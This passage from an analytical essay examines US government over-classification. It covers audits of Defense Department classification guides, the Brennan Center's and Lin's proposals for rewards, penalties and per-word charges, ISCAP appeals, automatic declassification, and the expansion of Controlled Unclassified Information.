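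The Defense Department also seems not to have known how many guides it had. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Reports "Impressive Strides" in Updating Classification* lists interim figures for February 2012 of 820 guides for the Navy and 363 for the Army. By June, the totals had risen to 988 and 417, even though both services were canceling guides. They are unlikely to have written more than 200 new ones in four months, so they were probably still finding old ones.

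### The later rounds and the Defense audit

Agencies completed a second round of reviews in 2017. The Director of National Intelligence had asked the intelligence agencies to study four more ambitious changes as part of that round: having fewer original classification authorities, declassifying more at their own discretion, writing one guide for all the intelligence agencies, and removing the Confidential level from their guides. His own office had already cut its original classification authorities from 24 to 10 by taking the power from officials who did not use it. The Defense guides that auditors examined a few years later still used Confidential.

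The Information Security Oversight Office's web page on the reviews, *Fundamental Classification Guidance Review (FCGR)*, gives no government-wide total for 2017 or for the third round in 2022. A review can change very little. ODNI reported that in 2022 it examined all 45 of its guides and did not cancel, merge or modify any of them. It had eliminated 58 others since 2017, but it did so because research programs had closed or the guides had expired. ODNI's reviewers checked that every entry cited one of the order's reasons for secrecy and that the guides met the other formal requirements, but a guide can pass those checks even if it sets the classification level too high for every entry.

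The Defense inspector general's 2022 audit tested the guides more thoroughly. The auditors drew a random sample of 43 guides from a list of 1,501, and added seven that they had used before or that had known problems. Of these 50, officials could not find three and had not properly canceled four others that were no longer needed. The remaining 43 had the following faults, among others:

| Fault | Guides |
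|---|---|
| Nobody had checked for conflicts with other guides | 38 |
| No classification level for some information | 34 |
| No reason for classifying some information | 23 |
| No review in the past five years | 20 |
| No expiry date for some information | 16 |

The auditors projected from the random sample that all 1,501 guides had at least one fault. The undersecretary's office, which oversees the guides, questioned whether anyone could draw that conclusion from 3 percent of them. But the precision of a random sample depends on the number of guides in it, and hardly at all on their share of the total. If 7 percent of the guides had been faultless, a sample of 43 would have missed all of them only about 4 percent of the time. The auditors could therefore be fairly confident that at least 93 percent of the guides had a fault, but not that every one did.

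The faults vary in importance, and some are minor, such as failing to send a copy to the central index or lacking a training record for an approving official. Some of the conflicts between guides may have been justified. The auditors objected that two guides for space programs listed mission information as Unclassified while a third listed it as Top Secret, but satellites can have very different missions, and Defense rules allow guides to differ if they explain why. The missing levels are more troubling, because a guide that lists information without a level gives the classifier almost no help with it.

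The same inspector general's office was much more positive in 2013. It examined 254 Defense guides online and concluded that they gave valid reasons for classification and consistently included declassification instructions. It seems more likely that the later auditors read the guides more closely, counting missing information entry by entry, than that the guides became worse.

The auditors' findings also cast doubt on the earlier rounds of review. Nobody had reviewed the guide for US forces in Korea since 2005, or a guide for an advanced research agency's satellite study since 2007. Both guides should have come up for review in 2012 and 2017. The research agency was one of the three Defense bodies that had reported in 2012 that all their secrets were properly classified. The Navy had introduced a system in 2012 for finding differences between its guides, yet the auditors faulted 11 Navy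 guides because nobody had checked them against existing guidance.

Officials who wanted to make such a check could not rely on the department's central index. When the auditors first opened it, it had 62 duplicate entries and lacked 1,618 guides that parts of the department had in their own inventories. The center that ran the index had also stopped reminding officials when a guide was due for review. Its staff said a verbal agreement with the undersecretary's office excused them from doing so, but that office said no such agreement existed.

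Outdated guides can cause leaks as well as needless secrecy. In 2021, a classifier marked a document according to an outdated guide, and classified information ended up in several media outlets. This gives the department a reason to fix its guides even if it cares only about protecting secrets, but it may also influence how officials fix them. The auditors checked whether each entry had a level, not whether the level was right, so an official could fill all 35 gaps in the Army's satellite guide by writing "Secret" in each one.

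## Rewards, penalties and the duty to give reasons

An official who filled every gap in a classification guide with "Secret" would probably face no penalty, but one who wrote "Unclassified" could lose his clearance or his job if a damaging leak followed. Goitein and Shapiro argue that these skewed incentives are the main reason officials ignore the limits that presidents put on classification. In terms of the threshold model, they want agencies to penalize officials for needless secrecy and to penalize them less for honest mistakes in favor of openness.

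### Why officials classify too much

A Defense Department committee wrote in 1956 that superiors might severely criticize a subordinate for releasing sensitive information, but rarely did so for over-protecting it. Since then, presidents have formally toughened the penalties for over-classification. Nixon threatened repeat offenders with a reprimand, Carter added suspension and dismissal for officials who knowingly broke the rules, and the order now in force also covers negligence. Goitein and Shapiro found no sign that any official had ever lost his job or his authority to classify for over-classification. Twelve years later, Goitein (2023), in *Statement of Elizabeth Goitein*, told a Senate committee that nobody had ever faced serious consequences for wrongly classifying information, and that agencies had no way to identify the people who did it.

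Classifying a document also takes less effort than deciding whether it needs to be classified. An official can apply a marking in seconds, but to decide carefully he has to imagine how an enemy might use the information and how likely that is. Former officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense admitted that, when short of time, they classified virtually everything they wrote in preparation for a decision. Somebody at the Justice Department stamped "Top Secret" on the first memorandum authorizing waterboarding without following any of the other procedures, and the stamp alone kept the details from Congress and the public for years.

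Some officials gain from secrecy. A general told one expert that he read only documents marked Top Secret, which gives anybody who wants a general's attention a reason to choose that marking. Others classify to avoid interference. When the FBI was wiretapping Martin Luther King, an official explained in a memo that he had marked the material Top Secret to reduce the chance that a reader would leak it to King. For officials like these, *C* in the threshold model is negative, so they will classify a document even if they are certain it is harmless, and a rule about doubtful cases cannot restrain them.

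Insiders disagree about how common each motive is. One of Reagan's national security officials attributed as much as 90 percent of classification to agencies protecting their turf. Erwin Griswold, who as Nixon's solicitor general had asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, later wrote that classifiers worried mainly about embarrassment. Aftergood believes that very few officials knowingly withhold information they think should be public. These are all impressions, but the disagreement matters because a remedy for hurried decisions may have no effect on officials who hide information deliberately.

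### The Brennan Center's six proposals

Goitein and Shapiro would first require officials to explain their decisions to classify. At present, the official who classified the radar's range only has to be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do. Under their plan, he would have to describe it on a short electronic form, explain why he chose Secret, and certify that he had "no significant doubt" about the need to classify. He would see the written default on the form when making his decision, and if he had significant doubt, he would have to sign a false statement to classify the information. In an emergency, he could delay the explanations for up to ten days, but the information would lose its classification if he had not supplied them by then.

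Goitein and Shapiro see the extra work as an advantage because it would discourage people whose only reason for classifying a document is "Why not?" The total burden need not be large. If one in ten of the 49 million derivative decisions reported for fiscal 2017 required a five-minute form, officials would spend about 400,000 hours a year, roughly the work of 200 full-time employees.

The form would require derivative classifiers who rely on a classification guide to cite the exact paragraph and explain why it covers their words, while those who copy a marking from an earlier document would only have to name that document. Goitein and Shapiro reason that copying needs no explanation because it involves no judgment. But the lighter requirement is a weakness, because many officials already copy old markings to avoid looking up a guide, and the form would give them another reason to do so.

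The second proposal would have inspectors general audit individual classifiers. They would check every original classification authority each year where possible, and a random selection of derivative classifiers, by reading perhaps 20 to 30 of each person's documents. An official would face a second audit six months later if the auditor judged more than 25 percent of the decisions wrong or unsupported. Goitein and Shapiro set the limit that high to leave room for honest disagreement.

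With samples of this size, the audits would reliably catch only the worst offenders. Suppose the auditor reads 20 documents and judges each one correctly. An official who needlessly classifies half of his documents would exceed the limit in about 98 percent of audits. At a fifth, he would exceed it in about 20 percent, and at a tenth, in about 1 percent. In practice the figures would be lower, since Goitein and Shapiro expect auditors who lack expertise to give the classifier the benefit of the doubt. If the true rate of over-classification is near the tenth or less that inspectors have usually found, few officials would exceed the limit.

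But an official would also face a second audit for ignoring procedural requirements, and marking errors are so common that this could affect many officials. Auditors could easily spend most of their time on these errors because they are easier to prove than needless secrecy. Officials would then learn to mark their documents correctly while classifying as much as before.

The third proposal attaches penalties to the audits. An official who kept failing them would face remedial training, then a bad report in his personnel file, then temporary and finally permanent loss of his authority to classify. Permanent loss is severe, because a person who may not mark documents can hardly work with classified information at all. His manager's evaluation and bonus would suffer too, and an agency that failed to reduce a high error rate would have to submit a plan with targets to ISOO and the president.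 Goitein and Shapiro include managers because they think an agency's leaders set its habits. They credit the Energy Department's 1995 review largely to Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary, who reportedly acted out of horror at the department's secret radiation experiments on people.

Fourth, agencies would have to spend at least 8 percent of their classification budgets on training. In fiscal 2010 they spent less than 4 percent of a total that exceeded $10 billion. Officials can hardly be expected to accept punishment for breaking rules they were never taught, so the audits depend on some training. On its own, however, this is the least promising of the six remedies. Inspectors found errors in most of the Defense Department documents they sampled, even though nearly all of the department's derivative classifiers had reportedly taken training. A spending target also doesn't determine what the courses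 teach, so Goitein and Shapiro would require ISOO to approve the material.

The fifth proposal protects derivative classifiers who leave ambiguous information unclassified. An agency could punish them only if a properly marked source, a current guide on which they had been trained, or an explicit spoken warning had made clear that the information was secret. Goitein and Shapiro would give original classification authorities similar protection for reasonable, good-faith decisions. Unlike the audits, this proposal reduces the risk to officials of leaving information unclassified without increasing the risk to them of classifying it. It would also push guide writers to be precise, since they could no longer count on frightened readers to treat every vague entry as Secret.

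The staff officer's slide about half an hour's warning shows the drawback of this protection. If the guide mentioned only the radar's range in kilometers, the agency probably could not punish him for leaving the slide unmarked, although he would have exposed a real secret. Fear of punishment makes officials classify harmless documents, but it also makes them check documents like this one more carefully. Even with the rule, he would know that he had caused a leak, and colleagues might hold it against him.

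Finally, Goitein and Shapiro want to encourage employees to challenge markings they think are wrong. Challengers could remain anonymous and would receive about $50 for winning within the agency or $100 for winning an appeal to ISCAP, up to a yearly limit per person. After a successful challenge, the classifier would be punished only for breaking the rules willfully or egregiously, so that challengers would not feel they were informing on a colleague.

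### What agencies have tried

The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 allowed agencies to give employees incentives, including cash, for classifying accurately. None of the 13 inspectors general covered by CIGIE reported in 2013 or 2016 that an agency had given one, or that it had penalized anyone for improper classification. This does not prove that there were no rewards or penalties, because CIGIE lists no finding on the subject for any individual agency, and several inspectors general may not have looked hard. But a department that gave awards or suspensions would have had good reason to tell its inspector general. The Agriculture Department explained that it offered no rewards because its authorities already classified with care and it dealt with the matter through training.

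Obama's order does create one ordinary incentive by requiring agencies to treat the "designation and management of classified information" as a critical element in the performance reviews of people who regularly classify. In 2013, five inspectors general found that their agencies did not do this consistently. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, seven of the nine derivative classifiers interviewed said that nobody evaluated their classification work, and some warned that it would be hard to weigh against their main work. By 2016, 82 percent of the classifiers surveyed at the Defense Department had such an element in their reviews. At one of the two parts of the Transportation Department that inspectors examined, none of the sampled performance plans included one.

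Even where agencies follow this rule, it may not discourage secrecy. CIGIE describes the requirement as a critical element "on security". A manager can easily satisfy that by asking whether an employee locks the safe and never mislays a document, and so could give an excellent rating to someone who marks everything Secret.

Staff rarely challenge markings. Goitein and Shapiro report 722 formal challenges in fiscal 2010, about one for every 100,000 classification decisions, and fewer than half as many the year before. They calculate that even if only 10 percent of decisions were wrong, employees challenged about one in 10,000 of the wrong ones. This somewhat exaggerates the problem, because many of those decisions were e-mails repeating the same few facts, and one successful challenge to a guide can correct thousands of markings. Still, 722 challenges is very few for a workforce that included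 more than two million people with clearances.

Agencies have mostly responded by telling people that they may object. In 2013, only 37.5 percent of the Defense Department guides that the inspector general checked explained how to challenge a classification. In 2016, about 94 percent did (103 of 109). But only about 7 percent of the classifiers surveyed that year had ever questioned a marking. Challenges also go to an original classification authority responsible for the information, who may be the person who made the decision. In 2016, the Agency for International Development's inspector general found that the agency's written procedures set no deadline for answering challenges and did not mention that challengers were protected from retribution.

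### Whether rewards and written reasons would work

At the Homeland Security Department, 90 of 100 derivative classifiers told the inspector general that rewards might lead people to bring needless challenges for the money rather than to reduce secrecy. The inspector general did not pursue the idea of rewards. In the Federation of American Scientists' *IG Says Homeland Security Secrecy Program is in Good Shape*, Aftergood called the fear "totally speculative" and said the department should have tested it with a pilot program.

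The fear also seems exaggerated for awards as small as those Goitein and Shapiro have in mind. Agencies would pay only for successful challenges, so someone with a one-in-five chance of winning $50 could expect to earn $10 for what might be several hours of work. Few people would file a hopeless challenge for that. The 90 classifiers also had a stake in the matter, since some of the challenges would have been to their own markings.

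A more serious worry is that the money would change nothing. Everyone interviewed at Homeland Security knew how to file a challenge, and those who were reluctant said they did not fear retribution from senior managers. They held back because they did not consider themselves expert enough to contradict the person who had classified the information. Anonymity does not help people who think they may be wrong, and a prize paid only for being right helps little. Being able to ask a knowledgeable colleague informally whether the marking looked right would probably help them more.

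Aftergood had doubts about written reasons too. He argued that an official who believes in a marking will always find a way to defend it in writing, "no matter how eccentric or ill-considered it may be", as people who have sued agencies for documents know. He preferred to have people from outside the office review decisions together. Goitein and Shapiro had anticipated that officials would fall back on stock phrases, but they argued that even choosing the right phrase takes more thought than clicking on a marking, and that an auditor could penalize vague phrases.

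The limited evidence on this point is mixed. Some officials evidently abandon a marking when they have to defend it, as Defense Department offices did in nearly half of the cases where GAO's auditors questioned the need for secrecy. But the Environmental Protection Agency successfully defended the secrecy of its scientific data. In both cases an outsider was waiting for the answer. An official who fills in a form that nobody is likely to read has much less reason to be honest with himself, so written reasons will probably do little without the audits.

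### Putting a price on classification

The Brennan Center's plan relies on auditors to decide which secrets are needless. *A Proposal to Reduce Government Overclassification of Information Related to National Security* (Lin, 2014) proposes charging offices for every classified word, which requires no such judgment. Lin, then chief scientist of the National Research Council's computer science board, notes that classifying a document costs the person who does it nothing, and that people tend to overuse what is free.

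To find a plausible price, Lin divided the $11.6 billion that he estimates the government spent on classification in fiscal 2013 by the 80.2 million decisions it reported. This came to about $145 per decision. He assumed that a typical decision covers a paragraph of 40 words, which makes about $3.60 a word, and took that as the price of Secret information. He set Top Secret at ten times as much and Confidential at $1. Since officials already have to mark each paragraph separately, a computer can count the words at each level and work out the charge:

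charge = ($1 × Confidential words) + ($3.60 × Secret words) + ($36 × Top Secret words)

Suppose the staff officer's briefing on the radar is 600 words long, and only one 40-word paragraph reveals the range. If he marks every paragraph Secret, his office pays $2,160. If he marks only that paragraph, the office pays $144, and if he leaves the range out because his audience can do without it, the office pays nothing. Each office would receive a yearly budget for these charges. An office that received $50,000 and used $38,000 could spend the other $12,000 on other work the following year, while one that exceeded its budget would have to find the extra money elsewhere.

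This gives derivative classifiers a choice that the Brennan Center's forms do not. The officer must mark the range Secret if he mentions it, but he can leave it out. The charge gives him a reason to do so, or at least to keep the range separate from the public facts around it so that colleagues can quote those facts freely.

The price is a crude average, and much of what it covers, such as guards, safes and background checks, would cost about the same if the officer wrote one fewer secret paragraph. Lin accepts that agencies might have to set the price more or less arbitrarily, as governments do with fines. The charge is also the same for necessary and needless secrets, so an office that protects the names of informants would pay as much per word as one that classifies newspaper articles. Lin answers that people in each office know which of their secrets matter least and would cut those first.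 He also wants audits and better guides, because software cannot determine whether a secret is legitimate.

One reviewer warned Lin that analysts might save money by leaving out classified details that their colleagues needed. Lin conceded that this could sometimes happen, but thought that busy readers often prefer short reports and that the gain from sharing more unclassified information would outweigh the loss. To avoid hampering urgent operations, he would not charge for documents that an agency declassifies within weeks or months. A writer could also save money by leaving a real secret unmarked. The fear of punishment for leaks, which causes so much needless classification, would discourage this, because few people would risk their careers to save their office $144.

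That fear also limits what the charge can achieve, because the officer takes the blame for a leak while the office keeps the savings. Lin expects supervisors to pass on the pressure, since they could see how much each person was spending and give each one a budget. How well this worked would depend on whether supervisors cared more about the money than the risk. Congress could also remove the incentive by taking back whatever the offices saved.

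Lin offers a second version without money, in which an office earns the right to create new secrets by releasing old ones. At an exchange rate of ten to one, an office that created a document with a score of 10,000 points would have to declassify older documents worth 100,000. Documents closer to their expiry date would count for less, so one with half of its term of secrecy remaining would count for half of its points. This would stop offices from claiming credit for secrets that were about to end anyway.

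Several senators proposed a simpler charge in the U.S. Senate's *Classification Reform Act of 2023* (2023). A summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, a sponsor, calls it a "tax" on agencies based on how many classified records they produce. Federal News Network explained that every agency would pay into a fund for declassification, and those that classified the most new records would pay the most. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, the stand-alone bill's last action was referral to the Senate intelligence committee.

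Under this plan, unlike Lin's, an office that cut back would keep none of the savings, so the staff officer and his supervisor would have little reason to notice the tax. The plan would also depend on agencies' counts of their own records, and those counts have been very unreliable. The Treasury once reported about twice as many derivative decisions as its own offices had counted, and it would have paid the tax on all of them. Other agencies would soon find that the easiest way to reduce the tax was to count less carefully. Lin's software would avoid this problem by counting the words itself.

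Goitein and Shapiro, Aftergood and Lin all favored small trials before any wider reform. The Brennan Center's plan called for one or two agencies to try all six measures for two to three years while ISOO observed and published the results. Lin suggested that a few offices could begin by scoring their documents without charging for them, or by just recording how much they classified. A convincing trial would also need comparable offices that carried on as before, and reviewers who read the documents that officials had left unclassified. Without those reviewers, nobody could tell whether an office was classifying less because it had stopped keeping needless secrets or because it was failing to protect real ones.

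## Outside review, expiry dates and limits on what may be classified

Under the Brennan Center's plan and Lin's charges, the office that wants to keep information secret would still decide whether to classify it. Other reforms give that decision to somebody else, set a date on which the secrecy ends, or reduce the number of officials who can classify and the number of labels they can use. Presidents have tried several of these reforms since 1995, so there is more evidence about them than about rewards and fines.

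### An appeals panel that can overrule agencies

ISCAP, the panel that hears appeals against agencies' refusals to declassify, first met in May 1996, according to its archived page *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel*. A requester can appeal after an agency's final refusal. They can also appeal if the agency has not made a first decision within a year or answered an internal appeal within 180 days (ISOO, 2026). Federal regulations bar appeals over information that is before a federal court, or that a court or the panel has reviewed in the past two years (eCFR). After the panel's staff notify an agency of an appeal, the agency has 60 days to send what the staff need, and the panel's members eventually vote.

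The panel decides by majority vote, so the other members can outvote the agency that classified the document. Bush weakened this power in 2003 by giving the intelligence agencies a veto over the panel's decisions to declassify. Obama abolished the veto in 2009, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported at the time.

By the end of fiscal 2015, the panel had reviewed more than 2,400 documents and released more information from over 1,800 of them, or about 75 percent. These figures come from *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success?* (2017), a post on Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, whose staff often use the panel. The panel declassified only 694 documents in full, about 29 percent. In fiscal 2024, according to ISOO, it decided 14 appeals covering 33 documents. It released 20 in full and 6 in part, and kept 7 entirely secret. It therefore released at least some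 new information from 79 percent of them, but 33 documents are too few to show that the panel has become more generous, especially since 18 came from one appeal about military intelligence on Iraq in 1991.

The panel sometimes rules against requesters. In 2026, it upheld the secrecy of three entire documents and two CIA refusals to say whether certain records existed, according to ISOO's list of recent rulings, *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel*. That August, it released 38 documents from the files of an assistant to FBI director J. Edgar Hoover. The requester had apparently waited about 18 years, since the appeal is numbered 2008-026.

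Such waits are common because the panel decides so few cases. Blanton told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the panel had a backlog of 1,317 appeals in early 2023. It still had more than 1,200 in August 2026. In fiscal 2024, it received 34 new appeals, decided 14, and closed another 44 because they were ineligible or the requester had withdrawn them. This reduced the backlog by 24, and at that pace it would take about 50 years to clear.

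Agencies have caused much of the delay. ISOO reported in August 2026 that more than half of the pending appeals reached the panel because an agency missed a deadline. Under the new procedures, the panel can vote to send these cases back. An agency that failed to make a first decision within a year then gets another year, and one that ignored an internal appeal gets another 180 days. The panel's staff will track the cases, but the notice includes no penalty for missing the second deadline, so agencies may miss that one too.

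The new rules on precedent could matter more. Blanton complained in 2023 that agencies did not put the panel's rulings into their classification guides, so requesters had to contest the same issues repeatedly. Under the 2026 notice, agencies are to update their guides after each ruling and take it into account in later decisions. ISOO says the panel's staff will ask agencies to confirm that they have done this, and its own inspectors will check. If agencies comply, one ruling could change thousands of derivative decisions instead of one document. But ISOO inspected only five agencies in fiscal 2024, so most would be trusted to comply without inspection.

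### What the reversals prove

The panel's members come from the departments that classify, and they can read the whole document. *Declass Panel Helps Overcome Reflexive Secrecy* (Aftergood, 2009) points out that each time the panel declassified something, it was in effect overruling one of its own member agencies. This makes its record better evidence than complaints from outsiders. The record also adds to the evidence from ordinary review requests, 92 percent of which ended in at least partial release, because in many of the panel's cases the agency had already reviewed the document and refused to release more. But the panel often rules years after the refusal. Two of the appeals it decided in fiscal 2024 had numbers beginning with 2014 and 2015, which suggests they had waited about a decade. Some of the information may have become harmless in the meantime, so a reversal does not always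 mean the agency was wrong when it refused.

The reversal rate also doesn't measure what share of all secrets are needless. *Unlocking History* (2024), an article in the online legal research journal LLRX, says that a small group of researchers and historians file most of the appeals. They know from experience which refusals look weak. Suppose agencies refuse to release 1,000 documents and are wrong about 100 of them. If experienced requesters appeal 80 of the wrong refusals and 27 of the right ones, the panel will reverse 80 of 107, or about 75 percent, although the agencies were wrong only 10 percent of the time.

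Cases the agency never answered cause a different problem, because when the panel releases one of those documents, it has no agency judgment to overrule. Partial releases also count the same whether the panel restored one word or fifty pages. And the rate doesn't measure whether any release did harm. A panel that cared little about leaks would reverse agencies often too, though this one includes representatives of the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence, who have little reason to be careless.

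Judging by the record, moving a contested decision out of the originating agency often changes the result, although the passage of time may account for some of the reversals. But the panel reviewed fewer documents in about 19 years than the government classifies in half an hour, if officials make 49 million derivative classification decisions a year.

### The 25-year rule and its deadlines

ISCAP reviews a document only after someone has requested it and appealed the refusal. Clinton designed automatic declassification, which ends the secrecy of historical records after 25 years, to work without a request. Before his 1995 order, most classified records stayed secret indefinitely. Under the order, old records would be declassified if the agency did nothing. Agencies had five years to review the records that were already old enough, which ISOO estimated at more than 1.5 billion pages.

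They did not finish in time. The dates below come from *Can We Finally See Those Records?* (David 2013), a history of the program.

| Order | Deadline for the older records |
|---|---|
| Clinton, 1995 | April 2000 |
| Clinton, 1999 | October 2001, or April 2003 if the records concerned several agencies or intelligence sources and methods |
| Bush, 2003 | End of 2006, with extra years for some records |
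| Obama, 2009 | No new general date, but up to three years after one agency refers a record to another |

Bush's extra years could add up. Film and similar media got five more years, and records involving several agencies got three more. David gives the example of Army microfilm from 1962 that also concerned the State Department. It could stay secret until the end of 2014 instead of becoming public at the end of 2006, when it was already 44 years old.

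Agencies could also exempt records altogether. Clinton's order let them withhold information on nine grounds, add categories if ISCAP approved, and ask the president to exempt whole series of files. In 1998, the White House exempted 94.5 million pages at the CIA, about 60 percent of the agency's records subject to the rule. The FBI had already received a broader exemption in October 1995, when ISOO's director agreed to exempt all of its records permanently on privacy grounds. Eleven years later, the FBI reviewed its older files and found that it did not need a blanket exemption.

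Congress then slowed the program further. Reviewers had released some nuclear weapons information by mistake, and in 1998 Senators Jon Kyl and Trent Lott secured a law requiring page-by-page review of any files not certified as "highly unlikely" to contain such data. Very few files seem to have been certified, so a small number of mistaken releases added years of work to a program covering more than a billion pages.

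Most agencies also reviewed documents on a pass-fail basis, withholding a whole document if a single word was still secret. This saved reviewers from blacking out passages, but it made long documents more likely to be withheld. If each page of a 50-page report independently had a 1 percent chance of containing a secret, the report would pass only about 60 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰), even though nearly every page was harmless.

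Even so, the rule released far more pages than any appeals process could. Agencies reported declassifying about 1.3 billion pages between 1995 and 2011, out of perhaps 2.5 billion that fell under the rule. David doubts the total, because some agencies probably counted pages that had never been classified and several may have counted the same document. Even if half the reported total was wrong, 650 million pages would remain. But most of the pages that reached the public shelves were low-level records. The State Department declassified 84 percent of the pages it reviewed and the CIA 22 percent, although the CIA was the only agency that blacked out secrets and released the rest.

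The rule also never covered most classified material. David reports that only about 8 percent of classified records have been judged worth keeping permanently. Agencies may eventually destroy many of the others without the public ever seeing them.

Obama tried to speed up declassification in 2009 by creating the National Declassification Center, where staff from different agencies review old records at the National Archives. He told it to finish a backlog of about 400 million pages by the end of 2013. By the end of 2012, the center had sorted the whole backlog, which it counted as 361 million pages, but it had finished processing only 94 million, of which it released 57 million. It expected to miss the deadline, mainly because of the Kyl-Lott law. Ten years later, Goitein told senators that agencies declassified roughly half of the documents they reviewed and that about 600 million pages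 still awaited review. The State Department has since begun using software to help review its cables, and had processed 450,000 of them by June 2024.

Goitein and Blanton both want a date after which a document stops being classified, without review or referral to another agency. Obama's order moved partway toward this by generally limiting exemptions to 50 years, with up to 25 more for human sources and the key designs of weapons of mass destruction. An earlier fixed date would clear the backlog almost at once, but it would also release any real secrets that reviewers had not yet found. How much that matters depends on how many real secrets remain after 25 years. The pass-fail reviews don't measure this, because they count a 50-page report with one secret word as a secret report.

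Agencies also have to believe that a fixed date will hold. After presidents postponed the deadline in 1999 and 2003, agencies had reason to expect another postponement if they fell behind. Blanton thinks short time limits set at classification could work better, because they make the official consider when the risk will fade. He says choosing ten years or less seems to have worked, but concedes that the results have not yet appeared in historical records.

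### Aftergood's conditions for success

Most attempts to reduce secrecy have failed, so Aftergood looked for the few that succeeded. In its summary of his 2009 paper, the Federation of American Scientists singles out ISCAP and the Energy Department's 1995 review of its own classification guides. Aftergood concluded from ISCAP that someone outside the agency that imposed the secrecy must have authority to end it, and from the Energy Department's work that agencies' classification guides need careful independent review, with advice from the public.

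He applied the first condition to the clause on doubt, which Obama was then considering restoring. He argued that the clause would be useless if it applied only when "such doubt arose in the mind of the classifier". He expected significant changes if ISOO's staff, inspectors general or judges could overrule a classification because they doubted it. Obama restored the clause that December but did not let anyone else overrule the classifier on the basis of doubt.

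Aftergood drew these conditions from successful reforms, and failed reforms may have met them too. Both of his cases began in 1995, when the end of the Cold War had made many secrets obsolete. The National Declassification Center is a rough comparison, because Obama's staff rejected a proposal to let it declassify historical records without the originating agency's consent. One official called the proposal "a bridge too far". In 2023, Blanton said that the center did not work and quoted a former employee who called it "afraid of its own shadow". This fits Aftergood's first condition. But the center also had to handle hundreds of millions of pages and carry out nuclear reviews that Congress required, so greater authority might have helped with only part of its backlog.

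The authority to overrule agencies is not enough either. ISCAP has had it for three decades, but decided only 14 appeals in fiscal 2024. To reduce secrecy substantially, an outside body probably also needs enough staff to use its authority and a way to get its rulings into the classification guides.

### Fewer classifiers and fewer levels

Another approach is to let fewer people create secrets. The number of original classification authorities in the government fell 30 percent, from 2,362 in fiscal 2011 to 1,661 in fiscal 2024. The effect on the number of secrets is unknown, because ISOO's counts of classification decisions were unreliable and end in 2017.

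Cutting the number of officials with original classification authority probably has a small effect. Some agencies have made cuts by removing people who never used the power, which prevents no secrets. Nearly all classification decisions are also derivative, meaning that they carry forward earlier decisions. John Fitzpatrick, the former ISOO director, told senators in 2023 that 4.5 million people had clearances and could create a classified record, mostly by copying earlier decisions. Taking original authority from 701 officials does not affect what those millions do with existing secrets. It could still help if the remaining authorities were more expert or more selective, since nobody could copy a secret they had declined to create. To find out, an agency would need to compare what its authorities decided before and after the cut, not just count them.

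Governments can also reduce the number of classification levels. In April 2014, the United Kingdom replaced Protect, Restricted, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret with three levels: Official, Secret and Top Secret. Official covers almost all routine government work, including papers that previously carried no marking. Officials can add "Sensitive" to Official documents that need more careful handling.

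Counting labels cannot show whether this reduced secrecy. Abolishing the Confidential level was bound to reduce the number of new Confidential documents, and including ordinary paperwork in the lowest level was bound to increase the total there. A useful evaluation would examine the kinds of documents that officials used to mark Confidential and measure how many were now marked Secret, how many were marked Official, and whether the public could obtain more of them.

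US Senator Roger Marshall raised the same problem in 2023. He asked Blanton whether, if Congress abolished the Confidential level, agencies should have to move Confidential information down to Unclassified so that they could not raise it to Secret. Blanton replied that they had to release the material, "not just change the label on it". An official who fears blame for a leak will presumably choose Secret over no protection. If there is an unclassified label that still restricts access, he may choose that instead, and the public will see no more than before.

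### Secrecy under an unclassified label

The US government already has such a label. For decades, agencies invented their own markings for sensitive information that was not classified, such as "For Official Use Only", and the rules often differed between agencies. In 2010, Obama ordered them to adopt a single system, Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI). A document can be CUI only if some law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits restrictions on it. The order also tells officials not to designate information as CUI if there is significant doubt about whether they should.

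In practice, some people did the reverse. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* quotes Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who recalled that when he was a contractor, the general advice was "when in doubt, mark it as CUI". This is one man's recollection, and he opposes the Pentagon's plans for CUI. But it closely resembles what Justice Department officials told auditors about classified information, and the written rule in both systems is the opposite.

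Agencies have also been slow to replace the old labels with the new system. They were supposed to issue their CUI policies by the end of 2020, but only half of the 82 agencies that ISOO tracked had done so by the end of fiscal 2024. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not expect to finish until the end of 2029. Many agencies slowed down after June 2022 because the White House had begun a review of the classification rules that might also have replaced the CUI order. That review had produced no new policy by the end of 2024. In September 2026, ISOO issued two more notices on how to carry out the 2010 order.

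None of this proves that secrets have moved from classified files into CUI. To show that, someone would have to trace particular subjects and find that agencies had declassified them and then restricted them as CUI. CUI also covers information that was never a candidate for classification, such as private business data. The danger is easier to see in the Pentagon's June 2026 request to Congress.

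Marking a document as controlled unclassified information (CUI) does not allow an agency to withhold it under the Freedom of Information Act; the agency must still find an exemption that fits. The Pentagon wants a new exemption for CUI that would reveal vulnerabilities in defense operations, if the defense secretary determines in writing that the harm of disclosure outweighs the public interest. According to *Pentagon seeks extraordinary new power to evade transparency*, an article from the Reporters Committee, a press freedom group, the secretary could also designate information as CUI himself. State and local governments holding such information could not release it, even if their own laws required them to.

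The Pentagon said the exemption would bring "more uniform protection and more consistent withholding decisions". The proposal includes a public-interest test, which Obama's conditions for classifying information lack. But the secretary who wants the information kept secret would also judge whether the public needs it, and ISCAP was designed to correct that arrangement.

Williams asked why anybody would mark information as CUI for national security reasons instead of classifying it. One reason, the Reporters Committee suggests, is that the proposed exemption lacks two limits that apply to classification. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, and classified information is supposed to become public eventually. If Congress approved the exemption, officials who could not meet the standard for classification, or who wanted to avoid the 25-year rule,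 would have another way to keep information from the public. Stricter classification rules would give them more reason to use it.

The request was only a proposal when CBS News reported on it. The Pentagon had sent it in late June, but House and Senate committees had already finished their drafts of the annual defense bill, and it was unclear whether Congress would add it. A draft of the 2017 bill had contained another exemption, for military tactics and rules of engagement, and a coalition of oversight groups had objected.

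### Legislation and orders since 2023

Congress has considered broader reform several times since 2023. The Classification Reform Act of 2023, with its tax on new classified records, was referred to committee but went no further as a separate bill. Some smaller changes passed in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024. The Public Interest Declassification Board, a nine-member advisory body, can now hire up to 12 staff if it has the money, and members whose terms have ended can stay for up to a year while awaiting a successor. These changes address Blanton's complaint that the board was withering for lack of staff and members, but agencies still do not have to follow its advice.

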